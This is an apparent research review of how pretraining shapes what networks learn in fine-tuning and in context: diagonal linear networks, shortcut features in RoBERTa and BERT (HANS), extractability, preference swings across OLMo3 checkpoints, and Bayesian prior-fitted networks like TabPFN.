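| Relative scale λ | Sparsity order | Pretraining dependence | Solution (b₁, b₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.89 | −0.89 | (0.65, 0.18) |
| −0.9 | 1.43 | −0.43 | (0.36, 0.32) |
| −0.99 | 1.23 | −0.23 | (0.13, 0.43) |

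As λ falls, the solution moves away from the feature that was strong in pretraining and towards the feature that fits the example with the smallest coefficient. In this network, the relative scale changes how the pretrained solution is split between the two layers but not which solution pretraining finds, so it affects only the later task.

The pretraining dependence is always 0 for features whose coefficient was zero after pretraining. If c and γ are small, the penalty on these features is close to the absolute-value penalty, so the network can add a few new features when the task requires them.

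### Which bias suits which task

The theorem gives the solution for a particular dataset. To predict the typical error on new inputs, Anguita and colleagues used the replica method, a technique from statistical physics for calculating the average behaviour of systems with many random parts. The method is not rigorous, although mathematicians have since proved some of its predictions for related problems. Anguita and colleagues also checked their error curves by training diagonal networks with 5,000 features. The theorem does not depend on the replica method.

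In these calculations, a tenth of the features mattered in the pretraining task, and the best starting weights depended on which features the new task used. When it used exactly the same features, a penalty close to the reuse penalty gave the lowest error. When it used entirely different features, a penalty close to the absolute-value penalty was best. When it used a small subset of the pretrained features, an intermediate penalty was best.

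These comparisons assume that pretraining found the true coefficients. With too little pretraining data, λ made little difference, because the network had learned little worth reusing. With more data, but still too little for perfect pretraining, a negative λ could help even when the two tasks shared all their features, because it let the network correct small errors from pretraining.

Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks*, reached a compatible result for a different simplified model, a network with infinitely many hidden units. Stronger feature learning in pretraining improved performance on the new task when pretraining data was plentiful, but when it was limited, performance could be worse than training from scratch because the features partly reflected noise. In that case, it was often better to continue learning features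 on the new task.

### Tests on ResNets and Transformers

Anguita and colleagues pretrained ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it to tell the other two apart, repeating this for fifty random splits of the classes. To imitate a negative relative scale, they shrank the starting weights of the earlier layers relative to the last ones, which improved accuracy after fine-tuning. Enlarging all the starting weights reduced accuracy. Shrinking the final layer before fine-tuning helped at intermediate numbers of examples. All three effects were in the direction the theory predicts, but the ranking of individual settings for the earlier layers was not always consistent, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

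They also looked for the intermediate regime inside the network. If fine-tuning selects some of the pretrained features, the network's internal representations should vary along fewer dimensions after fine-tuning, and nearly all of those dimensions should come from pretraining. The last layer showed this pattern. Shrinking the early layers also helped with a different optimiser, with a 60/40 split of the classes, and when the new task was distinguishing two classes of house-number photographs.

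The test on a Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, was much smaller. The model had a single hidden layer and learned modular arithmetic, in which the answer is the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. Anguita and colleagues pretrained it on addition and multiplication with three moduli, then fine-tuned it with nine moduli. Smaller starting weights in the embedding, the layer that reads the input, generally lowered the error. Moduli that shared no prime factors with the pretraining moduli were noticeably harder.

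These experiments show that the settings in the theory matter in deeper networks. They are weaker evidence for the trade-off itself, because the researchers could not control how many features the image tasks shared or how many each task needed. ResNets are also nonlinear and contain components that the diagonal network lacks. However, in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, the sizes of each unit's weights follow the same equations as a diagonal network's weights. The direction of those weights, which determines what the unit detects, also changes during training, and the diagonal network has no counterpart to that.

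### Three related calculations

Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, had already worked out the case in which the weights before pretraining are close to zero and the layers are balanced. There, the sparsity order and the pretraining dependence always add up to 1. Anguita and colleagues showed that this trade-off is a special case. With larger starting weights, the sum can rise to 2, where the penalty is plain squares and has neither advantage.

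Lippl and Lindsey also named the intermediate regime "nested feature selection" and found that it can be reached simply by multiplying all the weights by a factor below 1 between pretraining and fine-tuning. This improved a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. In a Vision Transformer, a Transformer for images, shrinking and enlarging the weights both reduced accuracy. Measurements of that network's representations suggested that it was already in the intermediate regime. The best scale therefore depends on the architecture, and theories of networks with one hidden layer cannot predict it.

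Shachaf, Brutzkus and Globerson (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers*, studied linear networks without the diagonal structure or a reset. They started from a known result for ordinary linear models, in which fine-tuning changes only what the new data determine and keeps the rest of the pretrained solution. Suppose the pretrained coefficients are again (0.9, 0.1) and a new example requires b₁ + b₂ = 2. The data determine only the sum, so the difference of 0.8 between the coefficients stays the same, and the result is (1.4, 0.6).

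Shachaf and colleagues proved, however, that in a linear network with very many layers, fine-tuning also rescales the part of the coefficients that the data don't determine. The difference between the coefficients doubles along with their sum, giving (1.8, 0.2), so their ratio stays the same. The reuse penalty gives the same coefficients. A deep linear network can therefore learn a new task from a single example if the task's true coefficients are a positive multiple of the pretrained ones, while a one-layer model still makes errors.

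The distance between two tasks' coefficients is therefore a poor guide to how well fine-tuning will work. Shachaf and colleagues tested this on pairs of digit-recognition tasks. With 15 training examples, plain distance had an R² of 0.68 with the accuracy after fine-tuning, compared with 0.89 for a measure that also took account of how the new task's inputs vary.

They also found a case in which freezing layers ruins fine-tuning. If a deep linear network starts from near-zero weights, pretraining on one task leaves its first layer sensitive to a single direction in the input. Training the later layers alone can then only rescale the old solution. Larger starting weights or several pretraining tasks might avoid the problem. This may be why frozen layers transferred much better in the image networks that Yosinski and colleagues studied.

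The reset in Anguita and colleagues' model also removes any preference for the signs of the pretrained coefficients. Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, kept the pretrained coefficients as the starting point instead. Their version is closer to practice in one respect, because fine-tuning a language model usually keeps its output layer. They took the difference between the sizes of the two layers' weights to zero and found that the main part of the penalty depends on which features pretraining used and the signs of their coefficients, but not on the coefficients' sizes. A new feature adds |b_j| to this part, while a pretrained feature adds nothing if it keeps its sign and 2|b_j| if it reverses.

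This makes correct pretrained features very easy to reuse, but it doesn't push fine-tuning to drop irrelevant ones. Declèves and colleagues proved that fine-tuning still recovers the true solution if the labels have no noise and there are enough examples. With noisy labels, training has to stop early to avoid fitting the noise, and their guarantee then doesn't rule out irrelevant pretrained features remaining.

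## Which of two features a pretrained network uses

In the diagonal network, every feature has its own weights from the start, but a language model has to learn its features from text. Pretraining can then affect a later task in two ways. It can teach the network to represent a feature, so that the network needs only a little further training to detect it. It can also make the network more likely to use that feature when a shortcut fits the task's training data just as well. A shortcut is a superficial feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general, such as a word that appears in every training sentence of one class. A network may represent a useful feature and still rely on a shortcut. For example, image classifiers sometimes use texture when they could use shape.

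### Twenty tasks with two rules that fit

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, measured the two effects separately. They used RoBERTa, a language model that Facebook released in 2019 and trained to fill in words hidden from a text. In each task the network had to sort sentences into two classes, and two rules, one based on grammar and one on the surface of the sentence, each sorted the training sentences perfectly.

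The grammatical rules used four features: whether the sentence had an irregular past-tense verb such as "slept", whether it had an adjective, whether its main verb was in the "-ing" form, and whether it was built like "Sue is eager to sleep" or like "Sue is likely to sleep". (Those two sentences look alike, but Sue is the one who is eager, whereas it is the whole event that is likely.) The surface rules used five features: whether the sentence began with "the", whether it contained "the" at all, whether "the" came before "a", whether it exceeded a certain length, and whether it was in title case. Pairing each grammatical feature with each surface feature gave 20 tasks. In one of them, the class depends either on the main verb or on the word "the":

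| Use | Sentence | Main verb in "-ing" form | Contains "the" | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase. | yes | yes | 1 |
| Training | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase. | no | no | 0 |
| Test | These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children. | yes | no | 1 |
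| Test | These reports that all students were building the school had impressed some children. | no | yes | 0 |

All four sentences contain a verb ending in "-ing", so the network can't just spot the ending and has to work out which verb is the main one. If it learns to look for "the" instead, it gets every training sentence right and every test sentence wrong. The test sentences also have a different structure from the training sentences, so the network can't succeed just by recognising a familiar template.

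The linguistic bias score is the correlation between the network's answers and the grammatical rule on such test sentences. It is 1 if the network always follows the grammatical rule, −1 if it always follows the surface rule and 0 if it favours neither. When the two classes are equally common and the network makes equally many errors on each, the score is twice the accuracy minus one, so a network that follows the grammatical rule on 90% of the sentences scores 0.8.

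Warstadt and colleagues pretrained 12 RoBERTa models on text from Wikipedia and self-published books, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They also tested the public RoBERTa, which Facebook had pretrained on about 30 billion words. They fine-tuned each of these 13 models on nine control tasks, one per feature, in which only one rule fitted the data. They also fine-tuned each model on four versions of the 20 ambiguous tasks: one with purely ambiguous training data, and three with 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of that data replaced by disambiguating examples that fit only the grammatical rule. They did all of this at three learning rates (sizes of training step), for a total of 3,471 fine-tuning runs.

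Most models passed nearly all the controls, but those pretrained on fewer than 100 million words did badly at detecting adjectives and the "eager" construction. Warstadt and colleagues left out the ambiguous tasks for which a model had failed the matching control, so the remaining scores reflect which feature a network used rather than whether it could detect both.

On purely ambiguous data, the 12 models mostly followed the surface rule. Only the public RoBERTa followed the grammatical rule with some regularity, and even it often chose the surface rule. Disambiguating examples changed this, and models with more pretraining needed fewer of them, so the preference for one rule over the other is a soft bias. The models pretrained on a billion words switched to the grammatical rule when disambiguating examples made up between 0.1% and 0.3% of the training data, and those pretrained on 10 million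 or 100 million words switched between 0.3% and 1%. The million-word models never fully switched. In the task that paired irregular verbs with title case, the public RoBERTa needed only 10 disambiguating sentences among 10,000, while the models with 100 million and a billion words needed 100.

The models learned to represent these features from at most about 100 million words, but began to prefer them only somewhere between 1 billion and 30 billion. The second figure is uncertain because Warstadt and colleagues had no models in that range. The public RoBERTa had also trained on news and web pages, so the kind of text may have mattered as well as the amount.

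The preference also varied with the shortcut. Most models did not use sentence length even without disambiguating examples, but they tended strongly to use title case and, somewhat less, the presence or order of particular words. The public RoBERTa usually used the grammatical feature rather than the word "the", even when "the" predicted the class perfectly.

### How easily a network can extract each feature

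Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, hypothesised that which feature a pretrained network uses depends on how much evidence the fine-tuning data contain against the shortcut, and on how easily the network can extract the correct feature compared with the shortcut.

They measured extractability by minimum description length, the number of bits needed to send the labels of some sentences to a receiver who already has the sentences. A classifier trained on the labels sent so far predicts the next block, and each label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the classifier gave it. A label with probability 0.5 takes one bit, and a label with probability 0.99 takes about 0.014. If the network already represents the feature in an accessible form, the classifier quickly becomes accurate and the total is small. Relative extractability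 is the total for the shortcut divided by the total for the correct feature, so a value above 1 means that the correct feature is easier to extract.

In their first experiment, Lovering and colleagues trained a small network, without pretraining, on 200,000 sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was always the presence of the number 2, while the correct feature varied between versions of the experiment. At first the two features always appeared together or not at all. The researchers then replaced some of the data with counterexamples that contained a 2 but not the correct feature. When the correct feature was the presence of the number 1, which is about as easy to extract, the network made no errors once 0.1% of the data were counterexamples. When the correct feature was that the first and last numbers matched, relative extractability was only 0.001, and the network kept using the shortcut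 even when counterexamples made up a large share of its data.

In the second experiment, five language models had to tell grammatical English sentences from ungrammatical ones. In one version, the correct feature was agreement between subject and verb, as in "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman", and the shortcut was that the noun just before the verb was singular. Changing "wound" to "wounds" makes the sentence ungrammatical but leaves the shortcut in place. For 20 such pairs of features, the researchers recorded the smallest share of counterexamples at which a model's answers became almost perfect.

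The easier the correct feature was to extract relative to the shortcut, the fewer counterexamples a model needed. The rank correlation between relative extractability and the number of counterexamples needed was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 (a Google model that learns by restoring missing stretches of text) and −0.50 for GPT-2. When relative extractability was high, models learned the correct rule without any counterexamples. BERT and T5 could learn all 20 correct features when there was no shortcut, so a model can fail to use a feature it is able to learn when another is easier to extract.

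These correlations rest on 20 artificial pairs, and Lovering and colleagues point out that they don't show that extractability is the cause. A small network whose only pretrained part was its word vectors had a correlation of −0.58, so the relation doesn't seem to depend on large-scale pretraining. Large-scale pretraining changes which features are easy to extract. Extractability plays much the same role here as the threshold in Anguita and colleagues' diagonal network, where a feature that pretraining used heavily is easy to use again. Nobody has derived one from the other, though.

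*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) used the same measure and found the same tendency in reinforcement learning. *MultiContrievers* (2024), a study of models that search for documents, cites evidence that the extractability of gender in a language model predicts its gender bias when it classifies biographies or works out whom a pronoun refers to.

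### Simple language and the rules of grammar

If pretraining determines which features are easy to extract, the choice of text should matter as well as the amount. Mueller and Linzen (2023) tested this in *How to Plant Trees in LMs* on a classic problem from linguistics, turning a statement into a question. Two rules turn "The dog is sleeping" into "Is the dog sleeping?" One moves the first auxiliary verb in the sentence to the front. The other moves the auxiliary of the main clause, which requires the network to represent the sentence as a hierarchy of clauses. For "The dog that has barked is sleeping", the hierarchical rule gives "Is the dog that has barked sleeping?" and the first-auxiliary rule gives "Has the dog that barked is sleeping?"

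They fine-tuned T5-type models on 100,000 sentences that fit both rules, then tested them on 10,000 that only the hierarchical rule gets right. Earlier studies had found that networks trained from scratch on such data don't follow the hierarchical rule. The fine-tuned models generally reached 100% accuracy on new sentences that fit both rules within the first 500 training steps, so ordinary test accuracy could not show which rule a model had learned.

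Mueller and Linzen pretrained the same eight configurations separately on 5 million words of recorded speech to children and on 10 million words of Wikipedia, which had about the same number of sentences. The models pretrained on speech to children did better in every configuration. In the best one, they moved the correct verb in 73% of the test sentences, compared with 46% for the Wikipedia models. Models pretrained on simplified English Wikipedia or ordinary web text needed about 100 million words to pass 50%, and those pretrained on standard Wikipedia needed a billion.

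This may partly explain why the RoBERTa models in Warstadt and colleagues' tests needed so many words of pretraining text, much of which also came from Wikipedia. The tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison, though.

Speech to children has a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences than Wikipedia, and Mueller and Linzen did not test the two properties separately. Pretraining on the 5 million words of speech alone gave 73% accuracy, but adding them to a larger corpus did not help. Accuracy went from 27% to 20% when they were added to 100 million words of Wikipedia, and from 67% to 60% when they were added to 100 million words of web text, though neither change was significant. Mueller and Linzen suggest that pretraining on speech to children first and on other text afterwards might work better.

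The preference depended on the network's architecture as well as the text it was pretrained on. Mueller and Linzen also compared published versions of T5 that differed in one dimension at a time, all pretrained on about 34 billion words of web text. Adding weights through more layers raised accuracy much faster than adding them through wider layers. A wide network with few layers did about as well on questions as a narrow one with many layers, and worse on the second task, turning active sentences into passive ones, even though the wide network had more weights.

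The evidence covers only two transformations in English, and the second was so easy that most of the published models scored 100% on it. Each small configuration also had only one pretraining run, so the differences between kinds of text could partly be due to chance.

### Word overlap as a shortcut for inference

Sentences written to be ambiguous show what a network can do, but not how often ordinary datasets have the same problem. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) examined MNLI, a collection of about 393,000 sentence pairs that crowd workers helped to write. A model must decide whether the first sentence (the premise) entails the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. The researchers suspected that models were using three shortcuts to predict entailment. The lexical overlap shortcut applies when all the hypothesis's words appear somewhere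 in the premise. The subsequence shortcut applies when those words appear next to one another and in order. The constituent shortcut applies when they also form a complete grammatical unit.

A test called HANS has 30,000 sentence pairs from 30 templates. The shortcut gives the right answer in half of the pairs and the wrong answer in the other half. For each shortcut, the table gives an example of its failure, the number of MNLI training pairs that support or contradict it, and BERT's accuracy on the HANS pairs where it gives the wrong answer. Pairs that fit a narrower shortcut also count towards the broader ones.

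| Shortcut | Wrong inference | Supporting pairs | Contradicting pairs | BERT's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 | 261 | 16% |
| Subsequence | "The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 | 4% |
| Constituent | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 | 16% |

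BERT did far worse on these pairs than the 50% expected from random guessing, although it scored 84% on MNLI's own test set and at least 95% on the HANS pairs where the shortcut was right. Three models without BERT's pretraining mostly did even worse. Crowd workers also found HANS hard, averaging 76%, but their accuracy was almost the same whether or not the shortcut gave the right answer, so the shortcut probably did not cause their mistakes.

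BERT never gave the right answer when subject and object swapped places, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". Other researchers had already shown that BERT's pretrained representations distinguish subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues thought it unlikely that fine-tuning on MNLI, a much smaller dataset, had erased the distinction. They concluded that training on MNLI had done too little to make the model use it.

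To test that explanation, the researchers added 30,000 HANS-like sentence pairs to the training data, about 8% of its original size. BERT then scored 100% on every part of HANS. Because the model might have memorised the templates, which were the same as those in HANS, they repeated the experiment with some templates left out. BERT did well on sentences beginning with adverbs such as "probably" without having seen that template, but it scored 0% on passive sentences where the right answer was entailment. The remaining training data still contained many passive sentences without entailment, so BERT had probably learned a new shortcut.

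Training can also stop a model from relying on a shortcut that its representations still encode. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) found that methods designed to reduce reliance on word overlap and negation made both features easier to extract. Extractability may predict which feature a model will use if it is measured before fine-tuning, but it is a poor guide if measured afterwards.

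### The few hundred examples that make the difference

*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) investigated why larger pretrained models did better on HANS. BERT trained from random weights scored 49.9% on the whole of HANS, which is what a model would get by always answering "entailment". Pretrained BERT scored 62.5%, and a larger version scored 71.4%. Two sizes of RoBERTa, which was pretrained on ten times as much text, scored 74.1% and 77.1%.

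Tu and colleagues' results suggest that even models with broad pretraining need some examples of a particular kind in the task's data before they can apply a rule to it. They counted 727 pairs in MNLI that resemble the difficult half of HANS, in that every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise but the premise does not entail the hypothesis. (McCoy and colleagues' count of 261 presumably used a narrower definition.) Tu and colleagues then removed non-entailment pairs from the training data, starting with those with the highest word overlap. Once 6.4% of the data were gone, most of the pretrained models were close to chance on HANS, though the largest RoBERTa did slightly better. Removing the same number of pairs at random made no difference.

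Those 727 pairs are about 0.19% of MNLI. Warstadt and colleagues' billion-word models switched to the grammatical rule in the same range, although the tasks are too different to read much into the match. In both studies, pretraining reduced the number of counterexamples a network needed to abandon a shortcut. The public RoBERTa sometimes needed none, but those tasks involved simple grammatical features. Inference depends on grammar, word meaning and knowledge of the world, and Warstadt and colleagues expected a preference for such complex features to require more pretraining.

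How much pretraining helps also depends on how hard the correct rule is to learn. Tu and colleagues repeated the study with pairs of questions, where a model must decide whether both ask the same thing. The shortcut is to answer yes if they contain the same words. "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" contain the same words but ask different things. The training data included 247 such counterexamples, yet pretraining brought little or no improvement on a test made of similar pairs, and every model scored below 43%. The test sentences were longer and more complex than those in HANS. When the researchers trained models directly on examples from each test, all of them quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on the question pairs after almost 12,000 examples.

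Fine-tuning for longer also helped. BERT's accuracy on MNLI's own test data stopped rising after about three passes through the training data, but its accuracy on HANS kept improving until around the tenth. The rare counterexamples take longer to learn, so developers who stop fine-tuning when ordinary test accuracy levels off will tend to stop too early. An earlier study that fine-tuned the same BERT model reported 53.8% on HANS, almost nine points lower.

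### Sudden losses during pretraining

These studies all tested finished models or compared widely separated amounts of pretraining, so they could not show whether the preference for the correct feature grows steadily. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tracked this preference through the pretraining of two open model families, OLMo3 and Apertus, whose developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

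Most of their tests use prompts and need no fine-tuning. In one, the prompt contains 32 solved arithmetic problems whose answers run 1, 2, 3 and so on. A shortened version would give 8 − 7 = 1, 1 + 1 = 2 and 192 − 189 = 3, then ask for 68 − 60. A model that continues the sequence answers 4, and one that does the subtraction answers 8. The solved examples fit both rules, so the prompt is a form of ambiguous training data.

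On this test, OLMo3 32B scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining (a token is a word or part of one), 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Between the first two scores, the model read less than 1% more text. Wen and colleagues found similar swings on other tests. Some prompts gave examples that all had the same answer, and others gave examples with the wrong labels, so that a favourable film review counted as negative. Another test asked questions with a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, the ball costs 5 cents, but the tempting answer is 10 cents.

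The swings affected fine-tuning too. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints on the distances between an unnamed city and known ones, then asked them to name the city. This ability appeared and disappeared from one checkpoint to another.

The researchers checked several ordinary explanations. General instability was not the cause, since the same checkpoints had stable scores on ten standard benchmarks. Badly formatted answers were not the cause either, because nearly all the tests compared the probabilities of the two candidate answers directly. Accuracy can jump when an underlying probability changes only slightly, but the probabilities also swung. The developers had shuffled the pretraining text, which rules out a planned change in the data. The models were not undertrained, since both families had trained on 9 to 90 times the amount of data usually considered efficient for their size.

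The swings might also have come from the weights bouncing around from one optimiser step to the next. Wen and colleagues trained an intermediate checkpoint of OLMo3 32B for one more step, and its answers hardly changed, even with a very large step size. Averaging the weights of five successive checkpoints made the swings smaller but did not remove them.

Wen and colleagues explain the swings by limited capacity. Early in pretraining, a model learns shallow circuits, such as those that copy or continue a pattern, and the circuits that perform the task must later compete with them for the same weights. The data in each stretch of pretraining may determine which circuits win. In the first version of the study, from May 2026, they said that the data do determine this, but they were more cautious in the September version.

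The best support comes from an experiment that continued pretraining an OLMo3 32B checkpoint on three selections of data. Randomly chosen data produced the usual swings between the shortcut and the correct answer. Data that had favoured the shortcut in the original run kept the model on the shortcut, and data that had favoured the correct answer kept it on the correct one. The choice of data can therefore control the outcome, at least on the one test tried. The experiment is weaker evidence about capacity, because it did not measure the competing circuits. The model could also be nearly tied between the two rules, so that small differences in the data tip it either way.

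The larger model did better on letter counting. OLMo3 7B copied the repeated answer at almost every stage of pretraining, whereas the 32B model often counted correctly but sometimes stopped doing so. Large models were similarly unstable on harder problems. Given roughly 90 minor facts about a historical figure, OLMo3 32B could name the person about 90% of the time from 2 trillion tokens of pretraining onwards, but its accuracy on further questions about that person ranged from 20% to 95% across neighbouring checkpoints.

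A checkpoint that did well on one test often did badly on another. Across checkpoints, the correlation between scores was only 0.43 even for two collections of film reviews with reversed labels, and it was below 0.1 between film reviews and topic labels. Correlations were higher in larger models, so their preference for the correct rule was more general, but that preference was still far from a single trait that a model either has or lacks.

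The choice of checkpoint affected the results of later training. A checkpoint from 4.5 trillion tokens had done well on these tests, and one from 4.9 trillion had done badly. After the same fine-tuning on mathematics, the first scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the second scored 29.8%. The first also beat the final checkpoint. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, had already found that OLMo-1B did over 2% worse on several benchmarks after instruction tuning when it had been pretrained on 3 trillion tokens instead of 2.3 trillion.

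Other studies suggest that the instability is visible mostly in fine-grained measurements, so average behaviour can be predictable even when it is unpredictable which of two rules that fit the training data a network will use. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* found sudden rises and falls in the loss on individual pieces of text, although the average loss fell smoothly. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) tracked how simple factors such as word frequency influenced more than a thousand language models, and found that all of them went through similar phases during training.

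This makes some earlier results less certain. The public RoBERTa was a single checkpoint, as was each model that Mueller and Linzen compared. Nobody has checked whether those models swing as OLMo3 does, but a difference between two of them could depend partly on when pretraining stopped.

### Whether simplicity predicts generalisation

In the May version, Wen and colleagues also used the swings to test the common belief that simpler solutions generalise better. If it is true, a measure of simplicity should be able to pick out the checkpoints that answer correctly.

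They tried five measures. Four were based on the spectrum of a model's activations or gradients on the test questions, which describes how many independent directions those activations or gradients vary in. A model whose activations vary in only a few directions counts as using a simple solution. The fifth measured how similar the gradients were for different questions. For each measure, they calculated the correlation with generalisation across checkpoints in every layer, kept the layer with the highest correlation, and averaged the results over 14 datasets.

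Many of the measures had average correlations between 0.45 and 0.54, but these figures are inflated because the best layer was chosen after seeing the results. In a model with many layers, some will correlate with the outcome by luck. Random numbers treated in the same way gave 0.4, so most of the apparent success came from the selection. The correlations were 0.7 to 0.9 on some datasets and absent on others. In some layers, the checkpoints that generalised well had the more complex activations.

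Wen and colleagues went further than their evidence when they concluded that they had falsified the belief. In their test, five indirect measures did not reliably identify the better checkpoints in two model families, but another measure might do better. The September version of their paper no longer lists this test among its main applications. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* studied a model made of many specialised sub-networks and used a different kind of measure, the routes that training examples took through the sub-networks. It reports that memorisation gives way to generalisation at different times for different groups of data, and that researchers can follow the change without a test set.

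The result is consistent with Mingard and colleagues' finding that networks are biased towards simple rules, because whether a simple rule is correct depends on the task. In the test with the solved sums, adding 1 to the last answer is arguably simpler than doing the subtraction, so a strong preference for simple rules would favour the wrong answer.

Pretraining also changes which rules are simple for a particular network. Described in words, "contains 'the'" is a simpler rule than "has a main verb in the '-ing' form", and most of Warstadt and colleagues' models followed it, but the public RoBERTa usually followed the "-ing" rule. Lovering and colleagues' extractability measures simplicity by the number of bits needed to describe a feature's labels given what the network already represents. It predicted fairly well which of two features a model would use. Wen and colleagues instead measured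 the complexity of a model's activity as a whole. A closer test would calculate the extractability of both competing rules at successive OLMo3 checkpoints and check whether the more extractable rule changes when the model's answers switch from one rule to the other.

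## Pretraining as a prior over tasks

In Wen and colleagues' test with the solved sums, two rules fitted every example, so the answer depended on which rule OLMo3 favoured before it read the prompt. Bayesian statistics describes such cases exactly. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each rule. It multiplies each rule's prior probability by the probability that the rule gives to the examples, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. These new probabilities are the posterior. To predict, the learner averages the predictions of all the rules, with each rule weighted by its posterior probability.

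In the Bayesian view of pretraining, the pretraining data provide the prior and the examples of a new task update it. Researchers still dispute whether language models work this way. One family of networks does so by design, because researchers choose the prior and generate all the pretraining data from it.

### Networks trained on a chosen prior

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) introduced these prior-data fitted networks in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*. The prior is a computer program that generates small datasets. At each training step, the program draws a random rule, uses it to label some random inputs, and hides a few of the labels. The network, a Transformer, reads everything else at once and gives a probability to each possible value of the hidden labels. The optimiser then adjusts the weights to lower the loss, and the program discards the dataset and generates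 another.

The loss on each hidden label is

−log q(y | x, D)

where D stands for the labelled examples, x for the input with the hidden label, y for its true label, and q for the probability that the network gave to y. After training, the weights stay fixed. A user feeds in a real dataset together with the inputs to predict, and the network returns its predictions in one pass. This is in-context learning with a dataset as the prompt.

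Müller and colleagues proved that the average loss over the program's datasets is lowest when q equals the exact Bayesian prediction for the program's prior. A flexible enough network, trained for long enough, will therefore come close to that prediction without having Bayes' rule programmed into it.

### A worked example with two kinds of coin

Suppose each training dataset is a series of flips of one coin. Half of the coins are fair, and the other half land heads 90% of the time. In 20,000 such series, about 1,250 of the 10,000 from fair coins begin with three heads, and 625 of those continue with a fourth. About 7,290 of the 10,000 from biased coins begin with three heads, and 6,561 of those continue with a fourth. Altogether, 7,186 of the 8,540 series that begin with three heads continue with another, which is 84%. The network's input doesn't include the type of coin, so predicting this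 frequency gives the lowest average loss, and training pushes the network's prediction after three heads towards 0.84.

Bayes' rule gives the same number. Three heads have a probability of 0.125 with a fair coin and 0.729 with a biased one, so the probability that the coin is biased rises from 0.5 to 0.85. The probability that the next flip is heads is then 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.5, or about 0.84.

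Now suppose that 99% of the pretraining coins are fair. After the same three heads, the probability of a biased coin is only about 0.06, and the network should predict heads with a probability of about 0.52. That prediction would reach 0.85 only after eleven heads in a row. Two networks with the same architecture can give different answers when given the same prompt because their pretraining data differed.

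*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) splits a pretrained network's error on a new task into two parts: its distance from the exact Bayesian prediction, and the remaining uncertainty about which task it faces. The remaining uncertainty doesn't depend on the network, and it shrinks as the prompt gets longer. For example, even a perfect Bayesian learner is unsure of a coin's bias after three flips.

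A prior can also exclude the true rule. If a network trained on equal numbers of fair coins and coins that land heads 90% of the time, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time has a prior probability of zero. After 70 heads in 100 flips, the Bayesian prediction is 0.50, because those flips are more than a thousand times as probable with a fair coin as with a 90% coin. More flips would not improve the prediction. If pretraining had covered every possible coin evenly, the prediction would be (70 + 1)/(100 + 2), or about 0.70. Leaving out a rule is a restriction bias, unlike a strong preference for fair coins, which enough heads can overcome.

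### From toy priors to real tables

Müller and colleagues first tested their networks on Gaussian processes, a standard model of smooth curves for which the Bayesian prediction can be calculated exactly. The networks' predictions were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. With a more varied prior, for which no exact answer was available, the networks came closer to the Bayesian prediction than two standard approximations did, and were more than 200 times faster.

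The researchers then tested the network on real tables of data. The prior for this test was a program that built random neural networks of varying shape and used them to label random inputs. The researchers simplified 20 public datasets to two classes each and gave every method only 30 labelled rows. The network had the best average rank of the eight methods, 2.8, compared with 3.4 for XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. It beat XGBoost on 12 datasets and lost on 7. It took 13 seconds for all the datasets together, while XGBoost took almost 21 hours, including tuning.

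A 55-line program defined a prior for handwriting by drawing random straight lines and treating each arrangement as a character. After fine-tuning on 30 tasks with real characters, the network recognised new characters from five examples each about as well as the best existing methods.

TabPFN is the best-known network of this kind. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues describe its second version in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025). For each training table, their program draws a random graph of causes and effects. It feeds random noise into the graph, then transforms the values along each connection with a small neural network, a decision tree or a step that turns numbers into categories, and adds more noise. It then picks some points in the graph as the table's columns and another as the value to predict. It also gives some tables missing values or distorted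 scales, so that the network learns to handle them. Training on about 100 million of these tables took two weeks on eight consumer graphics cards.

The evaluation of TabPFN covered 57 real datasets with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. On a scale where the best method on each dataset scores 1 and the worst scores 0, TabPFN averaged 0.939 on classification, and the strongest untuned rival, a tree-based method called CatBoost, averaged 0.752. TabPFN took 2.8 seconds per dataset and still beat the other methods when they had been tuned for four hours. With half of the rows, it did as well as the next best method with all of them, so a suitable prior helped as much here as doubling the data.

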